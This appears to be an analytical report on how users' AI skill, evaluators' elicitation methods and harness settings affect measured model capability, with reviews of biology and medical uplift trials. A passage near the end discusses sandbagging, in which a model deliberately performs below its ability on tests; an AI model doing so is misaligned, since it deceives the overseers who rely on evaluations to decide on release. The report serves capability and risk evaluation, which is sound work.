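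*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) provides more direct evidence about who benefits. The study randomly assigned 179 students at Texas A&M University to use either ChatGPT or other resources during three days of studying how language models work. Average scores rose more with ChatGPT, and the students who gained most had rated themselves beforehand as good at using AI. Neither their grades nor their prior knowledge predicted the gains. However, skill with AI was not randomly assigned, and because the exam was about language models, students who used them well may simply have found the material more familiar.

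*Moving Laggards* (Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger registered trial, which will randomly assign about 10,000 employees of a large European bank to be offered training, email reminders, both or neither. It will measure how well employees use AI as well as how much.

### Will the skill keep its value?

Prompting formulas seem to be losing their value. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested a prompt with strict rules, such as a ban on outside knowledge, on school maths problems. With GPT-4o, the rules raised accuracy from 93% to 97% compared with asking for step-by-step reasoning. With GPT-5, they lowered it from 96.4% to 94.0%, apparently because the model took the wording too literally. The GPT-4o result is weak evidence because it is a difference of four answers on 100 problems, but the GPT-5 comparison covers 1,317 problems.

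The effect of prompting techniques on newer models can vary by model family. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models from three families on 218 programming tasks. Techniques such as giving worked examples helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, and sometimes worsened its results, but newer Qwen models still benefited substantially. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

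Users also seem to leave more for the model to infer. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share that explicitly stated the action the user wanted fell by 14.9 percentage points. Newer models may handle vague requests better. When Potts and Sudhof reran their old prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without seeking a needed clarification in 21.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% for the original models.

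Better models may also narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users, and *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* includes a simple mathematical account of why. Let θ be the model's capability, s the user's prompting skill and x the effort the user puts in, at a cost of k per unit. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Quality rises with all three but can never exceed 1. The user stops when the next unit of effort would add less than it costs, which gives

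Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

Suppose k is 0.05 and θ is 0.5. A user with skill 0.25 reaches a quality of 0.6, and one with skill 0.5 reaches 0.8. If θ doubles to 1, the two users reach 0.8 and 0.9, so the gap between them halves.

Researchers randomly gave people either the image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. In one experiment, 1,893 people tried to copy a picture, and in another, 1,857 designed a logo. In both, DALL-E 3 improved the weakest results most.

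To separate the model's contribution from the users', the researchers also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. In the copying task, the newer model alone produced about half of the improvement. The rest came from people writing different prompts for DALL-E 3, which were 24% longer on average. In the logo task, the newer model alone produced about 93% of the improvement. Prompting therefore still mattered when people had an exact target to convey, although this evidence covers a single upgrade between two old image models.

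Automatic prompt rewriting did not replace the user's effort. When GPT-4 secretly rewrote people's prompts before they reached DALL-E 3, the benefit of the upgrade fell by 58% in the copying task, apparently because the rewriting added details that did not fit the target. The rewriting made no clear difference in the logo task.

But the participants learned to write better prompts in less than half an hour, without any training. A skill that people learn so quickly may remain useful but not give anyone much of an advantage.

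The equation also assumes that the task stays the same. If people use better models to attempt harder work, differences in skill could still matter. The 4-point gap in *Learning curves* comes from February 2026, so experience was still associated with success on fairly recent models, whatever the cause.

The parts of the skill most likely to last are those that give the model information it doesn't have. Liam Price needed only one prompt to get a proof of Erdős's conjecture, because a conjecture states exactly what would count as success. A café owner who asks "Should I open on Mondays?" hasn't said what would count as success. A model with access to the café's accounts could look up the takings, but the owner would still have to say whether a quiet Monday is worth having for its own sake.

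## Expert elicitation in capability evaluations

In a capability evaluation, researchers give a model a set of tasks and score its work, often to inform a decision about releasing or restricting it. A poor answer may come from a weak model or from a poor way of asking, so much of the researchers' effort goes into elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its elicitation protocol in July 2025. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and concedes that current methods often transfer badly between models and tasks.

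### How evaluators draw out a capability

Take an invented test of 100 problems. Each describes a failed laboratory experiment, and the model has to work out what went wrong.

The evaluators start with a plain prompt that contains the description and asks for the cause. The model gets 30 right, which is the baseline for later changes.

Next they read the transcripts and fix obvious failures. The model may have reached its length limit partway through some answers, or named the right cause in a format that the marking software couldn't read. Fixing these problems brings the score to 36. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a much larger review by UK AISI, which covered 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faults in tool use. Someone who looked only at the final scores would have attributed all of these to a lack of ability.

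The evaluators then add tools, such as a Python interpreter for analysing the experiment's data. The score rises to 50.

They can also let the model try each problem several times and select the best answer. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four tries. But a person or software has to pick the right answer. Picking at random leaves the success rate at 50%, while a biologist who always recognised the right explanation would get the full 94%. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model tends to fail on the same problems repeatedly. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the others, extra tries add nothing.

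Evaluators may also use an agent scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop so that it plans, takes a step and revises the plan based on the result. Some scaffolds have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. Finally, evaluators with the necessary access may train the model further on solved examples.

Evaluators should run the finished setup on problems they did not use while tuning it. Otherwise they may have fitted their prompts to the test, which would make the score too high. The AI Security Institute's checklist covers this risk and the risk of leaked test data, and it includes running a pilot study and using a proper baseline. The institute's researchers also report techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't waste time on them.

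The two kinds of skill enter at different points:

| Step | Where AI skill enters | Where domain expertise enters |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | Stating the task clearly | Choosing realistic problems and deciding what counts as right |
| Repair | Spotting cut-off answers, lost context and broken tools | Noticing a right answer marked wrong |
| Tools | Connecting them so that the model uses them properly | Knowing which tools practitioners rely on |
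| Several attempts | Generating and comparing answers automatically | Recognising the best answer |
| Agent scaffold | Designing the loop and the memory | Dividing the job as a practitioner would |
| Further training | Running the training | Writing or checking the examples |

How much domain expertise matters depends on the task. If software can check the answers, as when a computer program must pass tests, domain expertise matters little once the problems are written. It matters at almost every step if only a specialist, such as a biologist, can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

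### The elicitation gap on ARC-AGI-3

Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that such methods can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. At the low end, a model trained with $10 million of compute would perform like one trained with $50 million. The estimate is now out of date because it describes models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since built some of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into the models.

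A more recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, according to *Results*, a table from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model got this score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% with the standard setup.

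The difference lies in the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember. OpenAI had investigated the problem in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8% despite having solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

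The staff turned on two settings. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

Finding this fault required knowing how the models handle memory, but not being good at puzzle games. The improvement therefore came from AI skill, with almost no domain expertise.

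OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. The official test ran without them, even though ordinary customers get them by default. Not every elicitation gap, therefore, reflects the difference between an expert and a novice.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, and its post ends by recommending its own programming interface. But ARC Prize has since run adapted setups itself and found large differences too:

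| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other standard scores come from Faisal. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results table and was presumably obtained with an adapter for Anthropic's models.

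Anthropic's model leads on the standard setup, and OpenAI's leads on the adapted one. The gap between standard and adapted scores also varies too much across models for a single correction to work. An evaluator who added 17 points, roughly Claude's gap, to Gemini 4 Argon's standard score would still be 31 points below its adapted score.

ARC Prize has good reasons to keep the standard setup. Giving every model the same minimal interface makes comparisons between companies fairer and tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. But somebody assessing risk should usually care more about the adapted score, since a determined user has no reason to limit the model to that interface.

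Evaluators also decide how much computing a model may use before they stop it. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that the usual caps understate what AI agents can do. The institute tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with different computing budgets. Success rates rose by up to 25 percent with larger budgets, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Newer models benefited most. A cap that did not hold back last year's model may therefore hold back this year's, and make progress look slower than it is. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers work with the security company Irregular, reaches a similar conclusion about cybersecurity tests.

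### The argument for using experts

If setups matter this much, it seems natural to have experts build them. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Decisions about dangerous capabilities should rest on what a capable user could get from the model.
2. Expert evaluators get about as much from the model as a capable user would.
3. So if expert evaluators get a low score, a capable user could not do much better, and the result is reassuring.

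The argument is a good reason to distrust low scores from careless tests. A high score on a sound test shows that the model can do the task under at least one setup, while a low score shows only that the setups tried so far did not work. But both premises and the conclusion need qualifying.

#### Is a capable user the right one to consider?

Capability evaluations for the gravest harms should probably measure what experts can get a model to do. If a model could help somebody build a weapon, one competent group would be enough to cause serious harm, even if most users couldn't manage it.

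Malicious users differ in programming skill, scientific expertise and computing power, as the AI Security Institute notes, and may have one without the others. Good programmers might build an excellent scaffold for a model but be unable to tell whether its answers about chemistry were right. A chemist who could spot the mistakes might only know how to type questions into a free chatbot.

An evaluation team with a chemist, skilled engineers and plenty of computing power can estimate what the best-equipped group could achieve with a model. But the team's score won't show which missing resource would stop a less well-equipped group. To find out, the evaluators could repeat the test with one advantage removed at a time. For example, the engineers could choose among the model's answers without the chemist's help.

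Some developers already promise to match their elicitation to the threat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which says evaluators should extrapolate from the resources they used for elicitation to those available to the relevant actors. The assessment gives the company 75% on this criterion and notes that the company could say more about the resources it assumes those actors have. Without that detail, outsiders can't check whether the evaluators did enough elicitation.

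The relevant user may also be a novice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is still debated whether harmful capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or enable people with little prior knowledge. If novices are the main worry, a score obtained by experts overstates the immediate risk. The overstatement could be large, since the models in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues did far better with doctors' descriptions than with the public's questions. Trials that give novices a model measure the risk from novices more directly.

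Overstating a risk is often less harmful than missing it, though it does harm if it keeps a useful model from people who would have benefited. The overstatement may also shrink over time, because experts can turn some of their skill into software. All the winning entries in this year's ARC Prize competition are open source, as Faisal notes, so someone who could not have designed one can still run it.

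Domain expertise seems harder to package this way. A downloaded scaffold can keep the model working on a problem, but a novice may still be unable to tell whether the result is good. An evaluator concerned about novices should therefore probably assume that they have good AI skills, or at least good software, but much less domain expertise.

#### Do expert evaluators match a capable user?

Evaluators may do worse than users at eliciting a model's capabilities, even if they are more skilled, because they have limited time and money. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark, at six levels of reasoning effort with each of two setups. By its published figures, those twelve runs cost about $359,000. A search through every promising combination of prompts, tools and scaffolds would cost far more. Thousands of users can share that search and continue it for years.

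Elicitation methods also improve after a model's release. ARC Prize's table dates GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% to July 9, and OpenAI published its better setup for the same, unchanged model on July 29. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can respond to better methods by adding restrictions, but it can't add them to copies people have already downloaded.

It is hard to say how much elicitation effort is enough, and Google DeepMind has acknowledged that there is no clear boundary. One possible rule is to stop when further effort no longer raises the score. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, suggests that reporting the raw score is fine, given a reasonable budget, if the score barely changes with spending. If more spending keeps raising the score, METR suggests that the measure has to take spending into account.

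A score that has levelled off can still mislead, as GPT-6 Astra's results show:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard setup, the gains from each extra step of effort fell from 21 points to 16, then to about 5 and 3. An evaluator who saw only those results might reasonably have guessed that the model's score would peak somewhere in the sixties. But with the adapted setup, the model scored 98% even on low effort, and that run cost less than the standard run at maximum effort ($21,298 against $26,098). The gains had levelled off because of the standard setup, and raising the effort further would not have shown what adapting the setup could achieve.

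Expert teams can have blind spots too. Engineers may improve a scaffold for weeks without noticing that the model keeps making an error any biologist would catch and correct with one line in the prompt. Biologists may conclude that the model doesn't understand their field when the first half of the conversation is no longer in its context. "Expert elicitation" could describe either team, but the argument depends on evaluators having both kinds of skill.

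#### How reassuring is a low score?

It depends on how likely the evaluators were to find the capability if the model had it. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, as judged before the test, and d the probability that the evaluators would find it if it were there. Assume that a model without the capability never gets a high score. After a low score, the probability that the model has the capability after all is

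p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose, for illustration, that p, the prior probability that a model has a capability, is 0.3. If a hasty test would find the capability 40% of the time when it is present, a low score reduces the probability only to about 20%. If expert elicitation would find it 90% of the time, a low score reduces the probability to about 4%. In practice, nobody knows this detection rate, d, but evaluators can roughly estimate it by checking whether their methods recover abilities that a model is already known to have. GPT-5.6 Sol's success in mathematics and in other games suggested that its score of 7.8% might reflect a fault in the test.

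Even excellent elicitation technique may not help if a model deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026) lists sandbagging among the things users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz also finds the model highly useful to people who know how to engage with it, but says that most feedback on it has been negative. This is a commentator's impression of user reactions, but it fits the idea that a very capable model can still give many people poor results.

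The test may also consist of the wrong tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that evaluations of chemical and biological risk generally assess individual tools, whereas a real project might combine several AI systems. It concludes that it is unclear whether these evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. Better elicitation would raise the test score without making the tasks more like a real project.

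If the evaluators had both kinds of skill and the tasks were realistic, a low score is still good evidence for the weaker claim that users with similar skills and budgets won't get much further with the methods available at the time. It is weaker evidence about what a group could achieve with a hundred times the budget or with next year's scaffolds. Evaluators can allow for this by requiring scores to stay well below the danger threshold and by repeating the test when methods improve.

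### What a published score should state

Readers can apply these qualifications only if they know how the evaluators obtained the score, which academic papers often leave out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. A language model did much of the reading, and the audit checked a sample of its work against other models.

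Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of those with available full text disclosed whether it was on or off, and only 2.2% of abstracts did. The date of the test appeared in 18.4% of full papers. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, although the researchers had tested particular models in particular setups.

Many of the models were also well behind the best available when researchers tested them. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, or about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, the auditors had to estimate the test date for most papers. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may inflate the overall figure, or researchers who report dates may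 choose models more carefully. The audit doesn't show that any particular conclusion was wrong, since nobody reran the studies with better models.

Gringras and Salahshoor also show how small weaknesses in a setup could compound. If nine choices each preserve 95% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, the model retains 63% of its performance (0.95^9). If each preserves 90%, it retains 39%. They warn that real choices interact, so one can partly make up for another. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a single weakness lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by more than a third.

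They propose a 13-item reporting checklist and say reports should cover settings such as the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffolding and prompting. They cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, which suggests that papers omit some of these settings much more often than others. Of 159 medical papers in leading journals, 96.9% gave the model version, 49.1% gave the exact prompt, and 6.3% said whether the model had web access.

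Besides such settings, a report should say who did the elicitation, what they knew about the subject, how experienced they were with similar models, and how long they spent. The written methods may look identical whether a biologist or a software engineer chose among the model's answers, but in the invented laboratory test, who chose could account for the difference between 50% and 94%.

Where possible, evaluators should report scores at several budgets. Suppose the model in that test solved 50% of the problems at $10 per problem, 61% at $20 and 64% at $40. A reader worried about a well-funded group could see that the score was still rising slowly when the evaluators stopped, and one worried about people with free accounts could look at the scores for the lower budgets.

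Publishing both setups, as ARC Prize does, helps only if readers notice the labels. When GPT-6 Astra came out, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived based on the 99.9% score, when the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. The objection to the announcement is fair, but the headline is misleading because the 62.7% also came from a harness.

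## Trials that give a model to novices

Expert evaluators can estimate what a model can do for skilled users, but beginners may get far less from it. To measure how much beginners get, researchers run uplift trials, in which they give a model to some people, usually chosen at random, and compare their work with that of people who don't have it. As of July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven leading AI developers to have reported such a trial, with groups of 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Researchers published much larger trials in 2026.

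### How an uplift trial works

Biology trials typically count people without expertise in the field as novices, regardless of their skill with AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most such trials to recruit college students, who are likely to be motivated and to know something about AI already. These students may be new to biology but quite good at using a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends recording participants' experience with AI and planning in advance to compare those with more experience to those with less.

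The control group usually gets the internet without AI. This has become harder to arrange because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. A trial with this control group measures the benefit of AI in general. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's April 2026 report on the new model's abilities and risks) measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. To find out what a new model adds to the ones people already use, researchers need another group with an older model.

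The outcome may be a score on a set of questions, an expert's grade for a written plan, or a physical result in a laboratory. If few people are likely to finish the task, it helps to record how far each one got.

Some trials also aim to measure separately how much a model helps novices write a plan and how much it helps them improve one. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), one group of non-experts writes a plan without a model on the first day and revises it with a model on the second. Another group works without a model on the first day only, and a third has a model from the start. Comparing the third group's plans with the other groups' first-day plans shows how much the model helps people write a plan. Comparing the first group's plans from the two days is meant to show how much the model helps them improve one. But people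 might improve a plan on the second day anyway, and no group works a second day without the model, so the design can't separate the model's effect from the effect of a second day's work.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that a trial needs at least three conditions: people alone, people with the model, and the standalone model. They define two ratios:

U = (people with AI) / (people alone)

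S = (people with AI) / (people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher)

U measures uplift and S measures synergy. Suppose novices score 10% alone and 30% with a model that scores 50% by itself. U is 3 because the model tripled their score. S is 0.6 because their score with the model is two-fifths lower than the model's own. A trial can measure S only if it also tests the model by itself.

If nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that a model has let people do something they couldn't do before. The warning is reasonable, but a single lucky success in the group with the model would also trigger it.

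### Biology questions on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 biology novices eight sets of computer-based tasks related to biosecurity. Some could use several AI models from mid-2025 or earlier, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The others could use only the internet. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

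The abstract describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Novices without a model were right about 5% of the time, which gives odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a probability of 0.219/1.219, or about 18%. (Zhang and colleagues put it at just over 17%.) The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to accuracy between 12% and 27%. The wording would mislead much more on easier questions, because an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a score of 50% to only 81%.

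The results varied by test. Dashes mark scores that Zhang and colleagues show only in charts or did not collect.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
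| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the three of those four tests that appear in the table. The comparison shows that a novice with AI and plenty of time can beat an expert with less time and no AI. Experts with the same models and 90 minutes might have done much better than either group.

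On most tests, the best standalone model did better than the novices using models. On the molecular biology test, the novices scored about half as high as the models alone. A novice could have matched the models on a test like this by pasting in the question and submitting the answer. The models' own scores may also understate their ability, since the researchers used simple prompts and did little to elicit better performance.

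Novices clearly beat the models only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. But some participants found its questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The study used only 18 of its questions, so the novices' score of 27.8% would correspond to five right answers. If two of those five had come from the web, the score without them would be 16.7%, below the best model's 21.1%.

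Only ten people answered all the multiple-choice and short-answer questions, over two months. Most of them had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. Some of the study's participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so the novices' trouble was not due to a complete lack of AI skill. The study's main result depends heavily on those ten people, who may have been unusual, and this is a serious weakness.

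Misplaced caution may have been part of the problem. About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. As the joint-accuracy formula implies, checking helps only if the person can tell a wrong answer from a right one. These novices often couldn't. When they reported 100% confidence in an answer, they scored about 45% on average.

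The other 47 participants could program in Python and did longer coding tasks. On one of these, people with models scored 77.8% and people without them scored 16.7%. On another, both groups scored zero. On a long virology task, the group without models did slightly better, 58.2% to 53.4%, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. If so, much of the models' value on other tasks may have come from finding the right information.

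In 89.6% of cases, a language model that read the participants' notes found no mention of difficulty getting around the models' safeguards. The abstract also says that these participants reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the safeguards, which is a stronger claim. Participants who didn't mention difficulty may have had none, or may not have thought it worth writing down.

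### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of practical skills. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025 for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half were in biological fields, but none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Together, the five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

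The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The main outcome was completing all three central tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial provides little evidence about whether models help people finish. One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

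The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If models doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. By the usual formula, detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 400 people in each group, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest uplift that should cause concern. The interval excludes an increase that large for these tasks, these models and people like these participants.

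Partial progress gives more information, and people with models mostly did better on it. They had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but a modest benefit is the most likely explanation of the results as a whole.

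Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was larger, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). This result misses the threshold of p < 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI's effects. How much that matters depends partly on which error is worse, and Vaccaro and colleagues want safety researchers to worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. The strict threshold suits somebody deciding whether to buy AI tools for a teaching laboratory, but a p-value of 0.025 should be enough to prompt a closer look when the decision is whether a model is safe to release.

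Hong and colleagues also checked whether previous experience in biology or with AI changed the models' effect. They could do this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Neither kind of experience made a detectable difference (p = 0.27 for biology, p = 0.12 for AI). This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because the trial had excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience in biology. Everyone had also taken a four-hour course in using AI, which would have narrowed the differences in AI skill.

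People who used the models more or uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The models also made mistakes. On a task that involved choosing materials, people with models submitted their first requests sooner but were about as likely to ask for the correct materials as people without them. Better prompting might have prevented some of these errors, but it wouldn't have taught people manual skills such as pipetting.

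### The public and medical chatbots

Bean and colleagues published their medical trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the participants' conversations with chatbots took place in autumn 2024. Each participant received £2.25 to discuss an imaginary illness, so they had much less reason to persist than people who spent eight weeks in a laboratory.

The models alone named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts its success rate somewhere in the mid-forties. An answer counted as right if any condition on the list was relevant, and wrong guesses were not penalised. This scoring favours long lists, but participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

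Participants also had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, and participants using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The gap was about 12 points, compared with 60 for naming conditions. The models often gave the wrong advice about what to do even when they had a doctor's description of the case, so a patient who learned to use them perfectly would still often have been given wrong advice.

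The transcripts show that users differed in how skillfully they used the chatbot. Several users asked mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could suggest. One user held back some information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, a clever check that requires no medical training.

Trials like this would be much cheaper if software could play the patients. Bean and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o describe the symptoms to each chatbot in lay language. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people's choices varied.

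Scores on exam questions were no better as predictors of how well users did with a model. In several cases a model scored above 80% on licensing questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%. This is a problem for Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal to use benchmark scores to forecast the uplift from new models, so that researchers need not repeat a trial for each release. Benchmarks might still track uplift from one generation of models to the next, but Bean and colleagues did not test this, and finding out would require trials on several generations.

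### Why novices fall short of the models

In all three trials, novices got less from the models than the models' test scores would suggest. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Benchmarks may overstate what novices can gain, because experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Trials may also understate what novices could gain with practice, because participants haven't yet learned to use the models well.

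If novices had simply copied the model's answers on the multiple-choice tests used by Zhang and colleagues, they would have got the model's score, which was usually higher than their own. The gap on those tests therefore arose mostly because novices didn't use the answers the model gave them, and one sentence of advice might have closed it. This supports the second explanation. For a written task of this kind, someone assessing the risk of misuse should use the model's standalone score if it is higher than the novices' score, because a malicious novice could also copy the model's answers.

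In the laboratory trial, people had to use the model's text to do physical work, such as growing cells, and much of the difficulty would have remained even with a perfect written procedure. The first explanation is therefore stronger here. More skilled prompting might have helped them choose materials or diagnose failures, but the trial found no sign that using the model more led to more success.

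The medical trial falls between these. Participants had the doctors' written scenario, so they could have typed in the whole text and roughly matched the 94.9% the models achieved alone. The trial therefore understates what a practised user could do with the same materials. But a real patient has no such text and has to work out which sensations and family history are worth mentioning, which takes some medical knowledge or a chatbot that asks good questions. Even with practice, real patients would probably fall well short of 94.9%.

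Models have also improved since these trials. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% by itself on an updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 27.7% with models from mid-2025. A novice who only copied the model's answers would now score about twice as high on that test. Nobody can update the laboratory results in this way, because no benchmark measures how much of a better answer a novice could carry out in the laboratory.

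Trial conditions also differ from real life, with some making the work easier and others making it harder. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and free materials, but barred them from studying at home or asking anyone for help, and ended the trial after eight weeks. Outside a trial, a determined person could do both and might keep trying for years. In a post on lessons from the trial, METR (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

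### Whether to train the participants

If lack of practice is part of the problem, researchers could train participants before the trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, draws on interviews about how to run these trials. Most interviewees thought participants should have some training, or already know the tools, when a trial is meant to find the most a model could add. An untrained participant might not realise, for example, that a chatbot can examine a photograph of a failed experiment.

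The case against training is that trained participants no longer represent ordinary users. A health service wants to know how patients will use a chatbot at home, and few patients will have taken a course. Training can also make it harder to separate skill with AI from knowledge of the subject. An instructor who uses biological examples may teach some biology, and the researchers would then mistake the effect for better use of AI. Hong and colleagues avoided this by using general examples, and they trained both groups before assigning anyone to a model.

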